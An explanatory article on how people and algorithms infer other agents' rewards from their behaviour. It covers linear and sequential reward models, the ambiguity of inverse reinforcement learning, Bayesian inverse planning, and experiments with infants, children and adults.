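# How People Infer and Represent the Rewards of Other Agents, Including Non-linear and Sequential Rewards

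## What does it mean to model another agent's reward function?

People infer what others want from their actions. Psychologists treat this as part of theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states, and they describe it formally using a framework from economics and artificial intelligence. In this framework, an observer assumes that an agent (a person, animal, robot or program) has a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step to represent how much the agent wants it. Modeling the reward function means guessing this rule and using the guess to explain what the agent did and predict what it will do next.

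*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) compares how people understand other minds to reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program uses a model of its surroundings and a reward function to work out which actions will bring the most reward. People may represent other minds as something roughly like such a program. They would then predict actions by running it forwards with assumed beliefs and desires, and explain actions by working backwards to the beliefs and desires that produced them. In AI, inverse reinforcement learning refers to algorithms that recover a reward function from behaviour. The term "reward function" has no single psychological equivalent, though. Jara-Ettinger notes that some models treat it as a goal, others as a desire, and others as an intention tied to one context.

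### A walk to a café

Suppose a friend goes out for coffee. She walks past a café one block from her home, collects a parcel at a shop one block further on, and sits down in a second café a block beyond that.

A Markov decision process is the usual way to describe such a walk. Its states are the places she can be: the pavement outside the near café, the parcel shop, and the inside of either café. Its actions include walking on, turning back and going in. For each action in each state, the process specifies the probability of ending up in each next state. Her trajectory is the sequence of states she visited and actions she took. Her policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including those she never reached that morning.

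A feature is a measurable property of a state. Three will do for this walk: a block walked, which counts 1 at every place she walks to; the quality of the coffee she gets there, 3 at the near café and 5 at the far one; and a parcel collected, which counts 1 at the shop. The linear model then says that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w1 f1(s) + ... + wk fk(s)

Each weight w is what one unit of that feature is worth to her. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had a program learn a skill from an expert, whom they treated as maximizing this kind of sum over known features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) call it the canonical approach and trace it to programs that modelled their opponents at chess and to older work in economics.

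Rewards come one step at a time, and a walk has several steps. The return of a trajectory adds them up, multiplying each further step of delay by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R(s0) + γ R(s1) + γ² R(s2) + ...

Here s0 is the first place she reaches after leaving home. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Suppose her weights are −1 for each block walked, 1 for each point of coffee quality, and 2 for the parcel, with γ = 0.9. If she goes into the near café, she gets −1 + 3 = 2 and the trip ends. On the longer route, she gets −1 for the first block, −1 + 2 = 1 at the parcel shop, and −1 + 5 = 4 at the far café. The return is −1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 3.14, which is more than 2, so she takes the longer route.

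Computing the discounted total of each feature along the route first, and then applying the weights, gives the same number. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe these totals, called feature counts, as a compact representation of the trajectory. A third route, where she fetches the parcel and doubles back to the near café, is included for comparison.

| Route | Blocks | Coffee quality | Parcel | Return |
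|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near café | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Parcel shop, then far café | 2.71 | 4.05 | 0.9 | 3.14 |
| Parcel shop, then back to near café | 2.71 | 2.43 | 0.9 | 1.52 |

She takes the long route because of the parcel. If the parcel's weight were zero, that route would be worth only 1.34, less than the 2 she can get at the first door. She would also stay near home if she were more impatient. With γ = 0.5 and the original weights, the long route is worth only 0.5.

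### Three assumptions that usually travel together

That calculation depends on three assumptions: that reward is linear in the features, that the value of a walk is a sum over its steps, and that the reward of a place does not depend on what happened before she got there. Writers on the subject often make all three assumptions at once by writing down the formula, but they are separate claims about a person, and each can be false while the others are true.

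A linear reward function adds up the weights of its features, so it cannot describe someone who likes coffee with sugar but wants neither on its own, an example from Jara-Ettinger. If coffee and sugar each have a weight of zero or less, their sum cannot be above zero. A linear function also cannot describe someone who enjoys coffee and enjoys milk but dislikes them mixed. Adding a feature for the combination, such as "sweetened coffee", can always fix the model, so the claim that people assume linear rewards is empty until someone specifies the features.

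Summing rewards over time is a separate assumption from linearity in features. Suppose a walker who is afraid of dogs rates a route by its single worst corner instead of adding the corners up. Her dislike of each corner may still be linear in that corner's features. She would rather pass any number of quiet dogs behind fences than one loose dog. But if each quiet dog carries a small penalty, then under a sum enough of them would eventually outweigh the loose one, unless discounting shrinks the later penalties fast enough.

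A reward can depend on what happened earlier, as in Jara-Ettinger's example of a person who only enjoys coffee after eating. The usual kind of reward function gives the café the same number whether or not the person has had breakfast. This is called a Markov reward, and it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that models with Markov rewards can express reaching a goal at low cost, but cannot in general express going to a goal only after accomplishing a subgoal.

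The parcel in the worked example is a small case of this. The two points are attached to the shop, so a second visit would earn two more points even with no parcel waiting. Adding "has the parcel" to the state makes the reward Markov again. "Has eaten" and the worst corner so far can be added in the same way, but each added fact multiplies the number of states the observer has to consider. Some goals also can't be expressed by any reward added up step by step over the given states. Ho and Griffiths list several richer languages that researchers have tried for such goals, including temporal logic, finite state machines and small programs, and add that inference becomes harder and takes more computation as the language becomes more expressive.

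Together, the assumptions imply that two routes with the same feature counts are equally good, whatever the weights. But a person can still prefer one of them if they care about order, the worst moment, or combinations that the features leave out.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Now suppose the observer knows the streets and has watched the friend take the long route, but does not know the weights. The observer can infer only that 1.71 w1 + 1.05 w2 + 0.9 w3 (the second row of the table minus the first) is not negative. Many sets of weights satisfy this, including the original −1, 1, 2 and also −1, 2, 0, which describe a woman who loves good coffee and does not care about the parcel. Her returns for the three routes are 5.00, 5.39 and 2.15, so she too takes the long route and ends up in the far café with the parcel.

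Setting all the weights to zero also satisfies it. Every route then has a return of zero, so whatever she does is optimal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Ng and Russell with first noticing this problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Their rule of thumb was to prefer the reward function that puts the observed policy furthest ahead of the alternatives. This rules out zero reward, which makes all policies equally good. The rule is sensible, but it comes from the algorithm's designers, not from the observed behaviour.

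More observation does not resolve this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of the reward function remains undetermined for several kinds of data, given an unlimited amount. Some of the remaining ambiguity is only a matter of units. If all the friend's weights are multiplied by ten, the returns become 20, 31.4 and 15.2, but their order does not change, so the best policy is the same.

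Adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy when a process can end after different numbers of steps. Arora and Doshi say that an optimal policy stays optimal under any affine transformation of the reward, that is, rescaling plus a constant. This is right for a process that never ends, so long as the scaling is positive, because the constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy. But the friend's trip ends after either one step or three, so the constant affects the two routes differently. If we subtract one point from every step, the near café is worth 1 and the long route is worth 0.43, so she should now stop at the near café.

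The most instructive freedom is called potential shaping. Each place is assigned a number, called its potential, which can be anything except that it must be zero wherever the trip ends. The reward of every step then increases by γ times the potential of the place she arrives at, minus the potential of the place she leaves. If the parcel shop has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has zero, the step into the shop brings 10 instead of 1, and the step from there to the far café brings −6 instead of 4. Taken at face value, these rewards suggest that she loves parcels and strongly dislikes the far café. Yet the return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × (−6), which is still 3.14, because after discounting, the amount added on the way into the shop equals the amount subtracted on the way out. The other two routes also keep their old returns, so observing her choices among these routes could not distinguish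 the two sets of rewards.

People do not always take the best option, which helps an observer infer the scale of their rewards. In the softmax model of choice, an agent chooses better options more often but not always, and a parameter beta sets how reliably it does so. With beta at 1 and only the first two routes available, the friend would take the long one about 76 per cent of the time. If all her weights were multiplied by ten, she would take it almost every day. Skalse and colleagues find that when beta is known, choices determine the scale of the reward, but rewards that differ by potential shaping still can't be told apart. An observer who also has to infer beta can't determine the scale, because stronger preferences and more reliable choice have the same effect on behaviour.

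How accurately we need to infer another agent's reward function depends on what we will use it for. Copying somebody in a fixed setting doesn't require recovering their true reward function. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovered that reward function.

Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue for inferring an agent's rewards rather than only learning its policy because rewards, unlike habits, carry over when circumstances change. Economists rely on this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax. The researchers could not predict the effect of a tax cut from past behaviour alone, so they estimated what drivers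 wanted from cars under the existing tax and then computed what they would buy under other taxes.

This ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the parcel shop is shut. The friend with weights −1, 1, 2 now stops at the near café, because stopping is worth 2 to her and walking on is worth 1.34. The coffee lover with weights −1, 2, 0 walks on as before. Both accounts fit everything she had done until now, but they lead to different predictions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have even slightly different consequences in the new setting, a reward learned in the old one may be essentially unconstrained there. Their proof needs rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, so the result is less worrying for simpler reward functions. Because the two accounts differ when the shop is shut, an observer learns more from one such day than from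 another month of ordinary mornings.

Observers rarely see enough to settle what someone wants, but they form an opinion anyway, so they must be relying on prior knowledge. Jara-Ettinger argues that actions alone do not reveal even how many rewards and costs are involved. A friend choosing between two cafés, for example, might be meeting somebody, or have an appointment that rules out the farther one. He concludes that an observer needs strong prior expectations about what people tend to want and in which settings. Bayes' rule is the usual way to combine these expectations with what the observer sees.

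### People as observers, and people as data

Researchers use all of this mathematics to study both how people infer the rewards of others and how an algorithm can infer the rewards of people. The two questions are easy to confuse because a paper on either will contain the same Markov decision process and quite possibly the same weighted sum.

People can infer another agent's rewards from far less data than machine-learning systems have used. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommended routes were 16 to 24 per cent better on the researchers' measure. A person watching a friend walk past a café has only that one trip to learn from.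 Jara-Ettinger compared infants with the neural networks of the time. The best network needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old, so an infant learning the same way would have to see almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day.

According to Ho and Griffiths, engineers often represent what an agent wants as weights on a list of continuous features and fit those weights to large data sets. Cognitive scientists tend to assume more structured contents, such as discrete objects, because they have to explain how people draw conclusions from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge.

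An algorithm for inferring a person's reward succeeds if it recovers that reward, or at least acts well according to it, whereas a theory of human observers succeeds if it predicts what they will conclude, including when they are wrong. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people watched artificial agents learning by reinforcement. The observers talked about the agents' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning, and the paper warns that people may attribute to an agent a task goal it does not have. An algorithm that made this error would have failed, but a theory of how people model rewards should explain why people make it.

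Results about algorithms apply to human observers only with some care. The proofs about ambiguity do apply, since a person who sees only behaviour can't extract more information from it than it contains. The linear model is a hypothesis about how people represent rewards. Its success in programs that fly helicopters or recommend routes isn't evidence that people think in weighted sums when they watch a friend go past the nearest café.

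## How can an observer work back from actions to rewards?

To apply Bayes' rule to the friend on her walk, an observer has to know how likely each of her actions would be given each thing she might want. In inverse planning, the observer gets these probabilities from a model of how people plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed inverse planning in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand each other's actions.

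### Running a planner backwards

The observer starts with a list of candidate reward functions and gives each a prior probability, which is how plausible it seemed before the agent moved. For each candidate, the observer works out the utility of every plan open to the agent, meaning the rewards the plan would bring minus its costs. The softmax model then turns utilities into probabilities:

P(plan | R) = exp(β U(plan)) / Σ exp(β U(plan′))

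The sum runs over all the available plans, and β again sets how reliably the agent picks the better ones. Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(R | action) ∝ P(action | R) × P(R)

The observer multiplies each candidate reward's prior by P(action | R), the probability that an agent with that reward would take the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the intuition behind this probability: the better an action is for an agent with a given goal, the more we should expect that agent to take it.

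Suppose a walker can go to place A, two steps away, or to place B, five steps away. Each step reduces her total reward by 1, and β is 1. Under hypothesis 1, she values both places at 10. Under hypothesis 2, she values A at 10 and B at 16. The observer considers the two hypotheses equally likely at first, then sees the walker go to B.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance that she walks to B | Probability after she does |
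|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 16 − 5 = 11 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A walker who liked the two places equally would go to the far one only about one time in twenty, so the probability of hypothesis 2 rises from 0.5 to about 0.95.

If A is also five steps away, a walker who likes both places equally goes to B half the time, and one who prefers B goes there almost always (0.998). The same choice of B then raises the probability of hypothesis 2 only to 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Her preference hasn't changed, but indifference is now a better explanation of her choice because reaching B no longer takes three extra steps.

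Turning down an option, by contrast, is stronger evidence of not wanting it when the option takes less effort to reach. If she goes to A when both are equally far, the probability of hypothesis 2 drops to about 0.005. If she goes to A when B is three steps further, it drops only to about 0.05, because she might simply have been avoiding the longer walk.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If β is 0.1, so that her choices are close to random, walking to the far place raises hypothesis 2 only to 0.57. If the observer starts by giving hypothesis 2 a probability of 0.1, the walk raises it to 0.69. If there is a third hypothesis, under which B is worth 30, and all three start out equally likely, the walk raises the third to 0.50 and hypothesis 2 to 0.48. The walk shows that B is worth much more to her than A, but it puts almost no upper limit on how much more, so only the prior can make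 30 implausible. Softmax also allows only for occasional slips, but an agent may have false beliefs or plan badly in a systematic way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that a few actions then often fit several sets of preferences.

### Rewards minus costs

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people understand each other in roughly this way from early childhood. Observers assume that an agent estimates the reward of each goal, subtracts the cost of reaching it, and pursues the plan with the highest utility, if that utility is above zero. The theory describes how people think others make decisions, so it could be right even though real decisions often violate the axioms of rational choice, as psychologists have documented since the 1970s. Similarly, a theory of intuitive physics can accurately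 describe people's mistaken beliefs about physics.

The evidence from infants mostly concerns effort. In one kind of study, infants watch an agent hop over a barrier to reach another agent until the infants lose interest. The experimenters then remove the barrier. Infants look longer if the agent keeps hopping than if it moves in a straight line, which suggests that they expected it to save effort. According to *AGENT* (2021), a test of commonsense psychology for machines, Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that infants also infer which goal an agent prefers from how much effort it is willing to make.

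A preference for short paths could explain some of these results without any idea of cost. In response, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite a study in which an actor switched on a toy using their head. Infants imitated this more often when the actor's hands had been free than when they had been full, as if they inferred that an actor with free hands had a reason to use their head instead. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested path length, time and energy directly against each other in infants, so we don't yet know whether infants have a general notion of cost or something narrower.

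By 20 months, children who see someone pull three toy frogs in a row out of a box of mostly ducks infer that the person prefers frogs, but they don't infer this when frogs are common in the box. Picking out rare toys takes time and attention, so Jara-Ettinger and colleagues treat this as another case where the effort someone puts into a choice reveals a preference.

Their experiments with older children test this more directly. Five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack once, so they weren't just counting choices. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the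 cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, though neither puppet had tried to climb. Being unable to climb would explain why that puppet took the snack it liked less.

Two-year-olds reason similarly about character. They watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several tries. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, the children still preferred to play with the competent puppet, but judged the clumsy one nicer. Helping would have taken the clumsy puppet more effort, so its refusal was weaker evidence about its motives.

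Researchers can test finer predictions with adults. In one task that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, an agent crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and can collect either of two packages on the way or leave both. The observer has to infer both costs and rewards from the same movements. From one path, for example, the model infers that blue terrain is easier to cross than pink and that the orange package is worth less than the white one. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) used short stories about food set in the United States. When someone in a story ate a food, participants inferred that the person wanted it more, especially if getting it took more effort. When the story didn't describe the physical situation, they assumed that the action had been fairly easy. The desires and costs they inferred also depended on how close the people in the story were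 to each other.

An observer can explain a long walk to B by a large reward at B, or by supposing that the walker enjoys walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow both explanations, but propose that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and turn to other explanations only when that assumption fails. Without a default like this, the theory could fit almost any judgement.

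### A student looks for lunch

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model that infers an agent's beliefs as well as its desires. In the animations, a hungry student leaves his office to find one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has two parking spots, and a building hides the far one. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

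The model treats the student as a planner who sees only what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses steps by softmax. Each truck has its own utility, and each step reduces utility by a small constant amount. In 73 scenarios that varied the layout, the trucks, the starting point and the path, sixteen people from a university subject pool rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot.

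In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only the path of an agent looking for its favourite food cart. They knew which carts it preferred and had to work out where all three carts stood, given that either of the agent's top two choices might be closed. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, on scenarios that the researchers had not used to fit the model.

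| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Without costs or false beliefs, the model predicted both desires and beliefs less accurately. We would expect this if people infer desires and beliefs together, because only some combination of the two explains the student's detour.

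The motion-cue model maps features of the movement, such as heading towards a truck, straight onto ratings, without a planner. It is a serious alternative because people might well have learned that someone who goes towards a thing usually wants it. It did as well as the full model on beliefs, but the researchers had to fit ten weights to people's answers in the first experiment and another 48 in the second. Its predictions of beliefs and desires also mostly fell into two clusters instead of following the gradations in people's ratings. It did worst on desires, which matter most for inferring rewards.

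The 0.91 correlation for desires mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Desire ratings differed a lot between types but hardly at all within them. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's desire ratings was only 0.07, which is not distinguishable from zero. A simpler observer who recognised the seven kinds of path and knew what each suggests would have matched people's desire ratings about as well. Belief ratings varied more with the exact geometry, and their correlation after the same control was 0.28. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have behaved as the student did.

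The experiment supports the idea that people subtract costs from rewards, but it provides little evidence on whether they build the reward itself from a weighted sum of features. The student eats one lunch, and the model gives each truck its own reward value, so it never has to combine features such as spiciness, price and portion size. Testing whether people use a weighted sum would require choices between options that bundle several features.

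### Copying and remembering

An observer could often copy another person's actions without inferring their rewards, so Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, designed a task in which copying fails. While in a brain scanner, 43 people watched another player choose between slot machines that dispensed three foods with different, hidden probabilities, but never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose for themselves, knowing that they would be asked to eat a food drawn from one of their own choices. They watched two players whose tastes they had learned beforehand, one with tastes similar to their own and one with nearly opposite tastes. Both players were programs, though a debriefing found that all the participants had believed they were real.

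Unlike in the food-truck study, observers here knew what the player wanted and had to infer where it was. Collette and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning because the observer infers the rewards behind each action from choices alone. However, the task tests how people use a known preference, so it provides only indirect evidence about how they discover one.

The researchers compared a model that infers the food probabilities with several others, including an imitation model that learns which machines the player tends to choose. For a fair comparison, they let the imitation model flip its values when the player's tastes were opposite to the participant's. The inference model fitted better for almost every participant. The raw choices also look unlike flipped imitation. Participants chose their best machine about equally often with both players, but they chose their worst machine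 more often and the middle one less often when learning from the dissimilar player. Flipped imitation would have made them choose the best machine less often and the worst more often with that player, with no change for the middle one.

Most of the difference between the models came from that middle machine. Collette and colleagues explain that the inference model's free parameters, which are meant to govern how beliefs change, can also capture how much each participant likes the middle food. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from describing participants' own tastes more flexibly.

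In the scans, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region that earlier studies linked to thinking about other minds, rose with the chosen machine's value to the player, for both players. If observers had been valuing the machines by their own tastes, activity should have fallen as the value to the dissimilar player rose, but the researchers found no region where it did. Observers with a stronger signal for the dissimilar player also learned more successfully from that player, with a correlation of 0.39.

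Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, base their model of the observer on memory instead of planning. They object that the Bayesian models assume exact observation and exact probability calculations, whereas people's decisions depend on what they can store and retrieve. Their observer stores each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome. How easily it recalls an experience depends on the experience's activation, which is higher the more recently and often the experience occurred. With their settings, an occurrence four moments ago adds half as much to activation as one a moment ago. The observer values an action by averaging the remembered outcomes, weighted by how easily it recalls each one.

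They tested it on grids of 11 by 11 squares containing four coloured objects and a few obstacles. After watching an agent in some grids, the observer had to predict its next step and its final object in a new one. Nguyen and Gonzalez used standard values for the memory parameters instead of fitting them, and they report that the model's predictions align well with those of human observers on the same task. This makes the match stronger evidence for the model, since a flexible model can often match people after enough tuning. The task is easier than the food-truck task in one respect. Each agent valued one object highly and the others hardly at all, so the observer could find the favourite without working out finer differences in reward.

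Part of their objection doesn't apply. The theory is that people expect others to maximize utility, and this can be true even if people fail to maximize it. Baker and colleagues suggest that violations of rational choice surprise us so much because we intuitively expect everyone to be more rational than they are. The objection about exact calculation is harder to dismiss.

### Do people do the calculation or only reach its answers?

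Baker and colleagues describe their theory as computational-level, the vision scientist David Marr's term for a theory of what problem the mind solves rather than how it solves it. Their program considers every combination of beliefs and desires at each moment, but they don't claim that people do. An observer could guess at the student's beliefs, infer his desires from the whole path, and then revise the beliefs. People might also have learned quick shortcuts to the same answers, as an artificial neural network can.

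In the slot-machine study, full Bayesian inference would have meant considering every possible sequence of hidden foods, which was too much to compute even for the researchers. They instead fitted a simpler rule. When the player picks a machine, the rule raises the estimated chance that it pays out foods the player likes, and it lowers that chance for the machine the player passed over. This rule of thumb, which moves beliefs in the right direction, is the model that outperformed imitation, and the brain signals correlate with its quantities.

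Some results are still hard to explain if people only store pairings of movements with answers. The food-truck model predicted where people would place the unseen carts, although its designers had not built it for that question. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) studied what people do while watching. In their treasure-hunt game, 206 players could watch an expert take one more step at a small cost, or move themselves at a larger one. On one map, players stopped watching after about four steps on average, by which point the expert was clearly heading for a treasure that required nothing the players were looking for. An observer who inferred no goals would have kept watching until the expert arrived. Across the maps, predictions from a model that inferred the expert's goal and weighed the cost of watching correlated at 0.83 with how long people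 watched, about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half.

So people seem to infer an agent's goals while an action is still unfolding, and to use those inferences. This favours some working model of the agent over a table of cues. It doesn't show whether that model contains anything like a list of weighted hypotheses, and Nguyen and Gonzalez's memory-based observer also applies what it has learned to new settings. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need cases where the accounts predict different errors, for example when an observer saw the most informative action long ago. This matters a good deal for the linear model, because if a fitted model only matches people's answers, its weights and sums may not describe how people think.

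### Agents who know they are watched

All of this assumes that the agent acts as it would in private. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and simulates a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches, infers what the buyer likes, and sets prices for a second purchase. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

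Suppose a buyer values the orange at 9 and the apple at 1, and the orange is eight steps away and the apple two. To simplify the simulation, assume that both sides always take their best option. If the buyer walks to the orange, she gains 9 − 8 = 1. But the seller learns that the orange is worth more than 8 to her and charges just under 8, so the second purchase brings her only about 1 more, for a total of about 2. If she walks to the apple instead, she loses 1. The seller, who began with no idea of her tastes, concludes that the apple is worth more than 2 to her, and the seller's best price for the orange falls to 4.50. She then buys the orange and gains 4.50, for a total of 3.50, so she does better by pretending to prefer the apple.

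In the simulations, a buyer who can predict the seller's inference takes a very close apple however little she likes apples. A more sophisticated seller expects this and ignores the choice of a close apple when setting prices. But when the apple is further away than the orange, the same seller treats a walk to the apple as very strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because bluffing would require the longer walk. A still more sophisticated buyer can do little to deceive this seller. Alon and colleagues did not test people on the task, and they cite an estimate that people average only 1.6 levels of this reasoning about each other's reasoning.

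Agents may also hide their preferences to protect their privacy, even when no price is at stake. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) gives the example of Alice, who avoids a blog because of what reading it would reveal about her. Her choices may then violate the consistency conditions that economists expect of anyone who cares only about the options themselves. An observer who notices this may guess that she is hiding something, and Alice may care about that inference too.

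An observer who wrongly suspects that someone is putting on an act will discard good evidence about that person's rewards. Alon and colleagues point to their earlier work on repeated games, in which agents who overestimated each other's cunning stopped trusting each other and lost reward as a result.

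## How well does a weighted sum predict what people infer from choices?

Psychologists have mostly used bags of sweets to test whether observers add up features. A bag can hold several sweets, so the observer has to work out which ones the agent wanted.

The additive utility model applies the linear reward function to these bags, so a bag is worth the sum of what its sweets are worth to the agent.

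The agent then chooses between bags by softmax, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's rewards from the choice. Economists call the softmax choice rule the multinomial logit model and have long used it to estimate what consumers want.

### One bag over another

Suppose an agent values each sweet at 3 if she loves it and 1 if she only likes it. The observer considers the two values equally likely for each sweet, and β is 1. The agent chooses a bag containing sweets a and b over a bag containing sweet c. How likely is it that she loves a?

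There are four equally likely combinations of values for b and c. If she loves a, her bag is ahead by 3, 1, 5 or 3 points, so the softmax chances of taking it are 0.95, 0.73, 0.99 and 0.95, which average 0.907. If she only likes a, her bag is ahead by 1, −1, 3 or 1, and the chances average 0.671. The probability that she loves a is 0.907 / (0.907 + 0.671), or 0.57, up from 0.5. The table compares this with three similar choices.

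| She takes | She rejects | Chance of this if she loves a | Chance if she only likes a | Probability that she loves a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.69 |
| a and b | c | 0.907 | 0.671 | 0.57 |
| a | c and d in one bag | 0.329 | 0.093 | 0.78 |
| a and b | c and d in one bag | 0.655 | 0.345 | 0.66 |

Adding b to the chosen bag weakens the evidence that the chooser loves a, because she may have wanted b, or just more sweets. Adding d to the rejected bag strengthens the evidence, because she gave up more to get a. The evidence is also stronger when the rejected sweet is more attractive to her. Taking a and b over c raises the probability that she loves a to 0.63 if the observer already knows that she loves c, but to 0.54 if the observer knows that she only likes c.

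With unpleasant items, an extra item in the chosen bag has the opposite effect. Suppose each item is an electric shock worth −1 or −3. Someone who chooses shocks a and b over shock c has accepted two shocks when she could have had one, so the probability that a is worth −1 is 0.78. If she had chosen a alone over c, the probability would be 0.69.

### Forty-seven choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested this model on 47 choices. These were all the distinct choices with up to five different items that met a few constraints, such as the chosen bag always containing a target item, X. They printed the choices on cards and asked 43 undergraduates to order them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked sweet X. Another 42 ordered cards on which the items were electric shocks at different places on the body,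 by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X. The researchers did not fit the model to the rankings. The model began with the same bell-shaped prior for every item, and changing its centre or width made little difference.

In the model, fewer than one agent in 1,500 would take X alone over a bag of four other sweets, so that choice raises the estimated worth of X from 4.00 to 5.73. Nearly every agent would take X and three other sweets over a single sweet, so that choice leaves the estimate at 4.00. Participants agreed with the model, giving the first choice an average rank of 44.4, the highest of all, and the second an average rank of 12.6.

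The researchers also tested whether people need all of Bayes' rule or only part of it. Two versions of the model used the full rule, ranking the choices by either the estimated worth of X or the probability that X was the agent's favourite. A third used only how likely the choice would be if X were the favourite, and a fourth used only how unlikely the choice was overall. The researchers also replaced softmax with two other choice rules. The table gives the rank correlation between each version's ranking and people's average rankings, where 1 means an identical order.

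| Choices ordered by | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated worth of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| How likely the choice is if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How unlikely the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Estimated worth, with bell-shaped noise in place of softmax (probit) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Estimated worth, with chances that rise in a straight line with utility | 0.96 | 0.71 |

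Two examples show why the two partial versions fail. An agent offered only one bag is certain to take it if X is her favourite, but she is equally certain to take it if X is not, so her choice reveals nothing about X. If she instead picks one of four bags that all contain X, an observer would have had only a one in four chance of guessing her choice, but that choice also reveals nothing about X.

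*Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) reported a preliminary version of this experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the 2011 paper, both full versions of the model were wrong by an average of 2.3 places out of 47 for sweets. For shocks, the average error was 6.7 places for the version based on estimated worth and 4.3 for the version based on the favourite.

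People also agreed less about shocks. Taking one shock over four is hardly informative, since almost anyone would, and the model based on estimated worth ranks this choice the same as having no choice. Participants put it in the middle, with an average rank of 23.5, but individual rankings varied widely. When Jern and colleagues grouped people by the similarity of their rankings, one group of 10 closely followed the estimated worth of X and another of 13 followed the probability that X was the most tolerable shock. Neither version of the model fitted a third group of six well, and 10 people didn't fall into any sizeable group. The correlation of 0.90 for shocks therefore describes the average ranking better than many individual rankings.

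### Inverting a choice or reading off cues

An observer could also infer a preference directly from surface cues, as in the motion-cue model of the food-truck study. In the 1960s, the social psychologists Jones and Davis proposed that a choice is especially informative about whether someone likes something when no other option offered it. Other cues might be the number of items the agent took, the number she turned down, and whether every bag contained X.

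The two approaches are easy to confuse because both can use a weighted sum. An observer who inverts a choice with such a sum attributes a linear reward to the agent, in which each sweet is weighted by how much the agent wants it. An observer who reads off cues instead sums over properties of the decision, weighted by how much the observer relies on each one, without attributing a linear reward to the agent.

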